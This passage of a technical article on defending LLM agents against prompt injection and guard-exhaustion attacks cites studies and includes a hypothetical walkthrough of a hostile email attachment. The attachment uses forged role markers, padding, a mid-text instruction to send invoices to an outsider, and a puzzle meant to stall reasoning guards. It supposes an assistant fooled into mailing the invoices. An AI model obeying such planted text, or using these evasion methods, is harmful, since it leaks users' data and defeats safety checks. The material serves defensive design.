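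In complete agent systems, the slowest single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. That attack came through messages between agents, a route on which checks took 8 times as long as normal on average. Token use also varied by subject, averaging 12.3 times normal on healthcare tasks and 1.3 times normal on legal ones. When several agents shared one guard, a single poisoned document made the others wait around two minutes and cut throughput by 23.3%.

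Planted text can also persist until somebody removes it. In a test with the coding agent OpenHands, a poisoned README file raised the guard's total time on a task from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. The file would affect every developer whose agent reads it.

Guards trained to answer briefly may resist this attack fairly well, which is more encouraging than the paper suggests. ShieldAgent, a guard for desktop agents, is trained to give a brief analysis and a verdict. To make it write 18 times as much, the researchers had to force it to continue past the point where it would normally stop, which an attacker who can only plant text can't do.

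Ordinary detection did not help, since Protect AI's detector gave the planted text less than a 0.1% probability of being an injection. Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guard is more vulnerable because it follows the false review more faithfully. Their evidence is mixed, because in their web test the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini 27.6-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 6.9-fold.

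### One hostile attachment, step by step

Suppose a stranger sends the email assistant's user a 60,000-token attachment that looks like a supplier's contract. Most of it is harmless padding, but it contains an instruction in the middle to send recent invoices to an outside address, wrapped in fake role markers to look like a message from the user. A time-consuming puzzle comes after the instruction. The user then asks the assistant for a summary of the day's mail.

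**Size check.** The software counts the attachment's tokens before any model runs. A strict product would refuse the file here, ending the attack. Suppose this product accepts long files but processes each one separately, with the system prompt pinned and room reserved for the answer. Without a size check, the attachment could push the system prompt out of the context window. It would also take up about 8.8 GB of KV cache on the Qwen3-8B server described earlier, so three such files would nearly fill the memory.

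**Safe encoding.** The server encodes any role markers in the file as ordinary tokens. Without this step, exact copies of the markers would probably become control tokens. The markers still look like real ones, though, so the model may mistake the instruction for the user's.

**Filter.** If the instruction is 60 tokens long, it makes up 0.1% of the attachment, and its position also makes it harder to find. In the LongGuard tests, Chen and colleagues found that guard models caught unsafe passages near the start or end of a 16,384-word prompt about 31 percentage points more often than passages nearer the middle. The product therefore splits the file into 118 pieces of up to 512 tokens, so that the instruction makes up about 12% of its piece.

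At the 0.5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the filter would flag a harmless contract of this length about 45% of the time, so the product removes only the flagged pieces. Suppose the filter still misses the instruction, because it sounds like routine business, and the puzzle, because it looks harmless. Without any filter, cruder injections would also reach the model.

**Model.** A current model would probably ignore the instruction and summarize the contract, although imitation markers have fooled strong models in tests. A model not trained to resist injections would follow such instructions much more often, so the next control would have to stop nearly every attempt. Suppose the model is fooled and writes a tool call to email the invoices.

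**Action check.** Ordinary code compares the recipient with the user's trusted contacts and holds the message because the recipient is not among them. Without this check, the invoices would go to the attacker. The summary could still contain false information. Comparing addresses takes the same time whatever the attachment contains, whereas an attacker could try to slow a reasoning guard that read the attachment.

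**Time and token budget.** The model may also have started on the puzzle. Before opening the file, the product set a limit of 5,000 output tokens per attachment, including reasoning. When the model reaches that limit, the software abandons the attachment, tells the user, and summarizes the rest of the mail. Without a budget, the model could continue to its maximum length, and software that automatically retries unfinished work would use more tokens on the puzzle. The time limit must also include the filter's 118 checks.

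### Which defence covers which attack

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends auditing defences by asking which mechanism each one constrains. The table does this for the main defences. "Covers" means a correctly configured defence blocks the harmful action or limits the work whatever the attacker writes. "Helps" means the defence makes the attack less likely to succeed or reduces the harm.

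| Defence | Injected wording | Many examples | Padding | Forged markers | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input size limit | Does nothing: one sentence is enough | Helps: fewer examples fit | Helps: less filler fits | Does nothing: markers are short | Helps: limits reading, not writing |
| Safe encoding | Does nothing: the words remain | Helps: invented turns lose real markers | Does nothing: filler needs no markers | Helps: stops control tokens, not imitations | Does nothing: the work is the same |
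| Filter on the whole text | Helps: misses some new wording | Helps: examples fill the text | Helps: less so as text grows | Helps: catches familiar forms | Does nothing: puzzles look harmless |
| Filter on chunks | Helps: misses some new wording | Helps: each chunk contains examples | Helps: finds short passages | Helps: catches familiar forms | Does nothing: adds more checks |
| Model training | Helps: attackers can adapt | Helps: extra examples gain less | Helps: newer models resist better | Helps: mainly against trained forms | Helps: resistance varies by model |
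| Fixed rules on actions | Covers: forbidden calls fail | Does nothing: the harm is in the answer | Helps: rules stay outside the window | Covers: the apparent speaker is irrelevant | Helps: can limit tool calls |
| Output filter | Helps: stops known secrets | Helps: checks the answer itself | Helps: checks the answer itself | Helps: stops known secrets | Does nothing: the work is already done |
| Token, time and memory budgets | Does nothing: a harmful call is short | Does nothing: a harmful answer can be short | Does nothing: a harmful answer can be short | Does nothing: a harmful call is short | Covers: limits the work |

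Only budgets and rules on actions cover an attack, because both are ordinary code that works without interpreting the text. They don't prevent harm from what the model writes. A chatbot with no tools must therefore rely on several partial defences against many-shot jailbreaking, while in an email assistant, rules on actions can at least stop a misled model from sending mail to strangers.

OverThink uses indirect injection to deliver a puzzle, but a token budget defends against it more reliably than an injection filter does, because the budget works even if the puzzle goes undetected.

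### Reasoning guards and quick classifiers

A reasoning guard can check what the agent is about to do against what the user asked for and what the agent has read. If the user only wanted a summary, the guard could flag "send the invoices to this address", which a quick classifier might allow. The extra analysis delays every action, and an attacker can prolong it.

Guards that reason can also miss a short unsafe passage in a long text. In the LongGuard tests, GuardReasoner-8B caught 88.4% of unsafe passages in 256-word texts but only 44.5% in 32,768-word texts. NemotronReasoning-4B's rate fell from 77.2% to 14.6%, a larger drop than that of several guards that give only a verdict.

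One compromise is to use the reasoning guard only for doubtful actions, as Gemini's Policy Guardian does. Attackers usually reach the guard through the fetched text, so a developer could also withhold that text and show the guard only the user's request and the proposed call. The guard would then have less information about why the agent chose that action, so it would probably make more mistakes on legitimate requests.

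The same compromise could reduce false alarms from chunking. A quick classifier could scan all 118 pieces of the contract and pass any suspicious ones to a reasoning guard to check. But an attacker could then write text that triggers the classifier to reach the slower guard, so the second check would need its own strict budget.

### What truncation leaves out

Cutting a long text before checking it saves computation and sometimes loses little. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a guard that compares each input with 100 stored examples. One part uses the main model's internal state after the model has read the whole input, and the other uses a small encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens.

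On harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the part that read only the beginning did better than the part that read everything. It scored 0.81 and 0.76 in the two set-ups, compared with 0.59 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The harmful subject ran throughout these prompts, so reading the beginning was enough to detect it.

The second task was to check whether a passage supported an answer. The question and answer came after the passage, so truncation always removed them from inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. This made the task impossible on those inputs, and the encoder did no better than guessing. It was also close to guessing on short inputs that it could read in full, so truncation was not the only problem.

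An attacker can choose where to put an instruction, and the contract's first 256 tokens might contain only names and addresses, so good results on harmful prompts are weak evidence of how well a defence would work on the contract. Ronchetti found a less risky way to reduce computation, which is to let the model read the whole text once and to score its internal state at every 256th token. Combined with stored examples of similar length, this method raised the average score on long harmful prompts from 0.55 to 0.83. It requires access to the model's internals, so developers who rent a model can't use it.

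Truncating the main model's input can also remove its rules, unless the software pins the system prompt.

### When a guard runs out of time

A time limit stops a guard from reasoning indefinitely, but the software then has to act without a verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested both obvious choices with a web agent on ten shopping tasks:

| Condition | Tasks finished | Average guard time per step | Checks that timed out |
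|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

Letting the agent act after a safety check timed out kept it working but removed the protection. In the checkout task, 10 checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the order without a safety review. Blocking the agent after a timeout prevented unchecked actions but stopped 34 of its 55 attempts, so the attacker still disrupted the service.

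With only ten tasks, the differences in the number finished could easily be due to chance. The paper also doesn't explain its timings. A 30-second limit should not produce an average of 57.5 seconds unless the software retried some checks, and a run without a limit should not have any timeouts. The number of blocked actions is better evidence of the problem.

If the guard times out, fixed rules could still let the email assistant read another message or draft a reply, but hold any payment, deletion or message to a new recipient until the user approves it. An attacker could then delay those actions but couldn't use the timeout to get them through unchecked. Zhou and colleagues did not test this policy, and it would leave an unattended agent stuck whenever an action was held.

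The software also has to recognize when a filter has interrupted it. Microsoft's content filter returns an error if it rejects a prompt, but if it removes part of an answer, it marks the response with a special stop reason. A program that doesn't check for that mark could treat half a summary as complete. If the program retries after every error, one hostile attachment could use up the budget for the rest of the user's mail.
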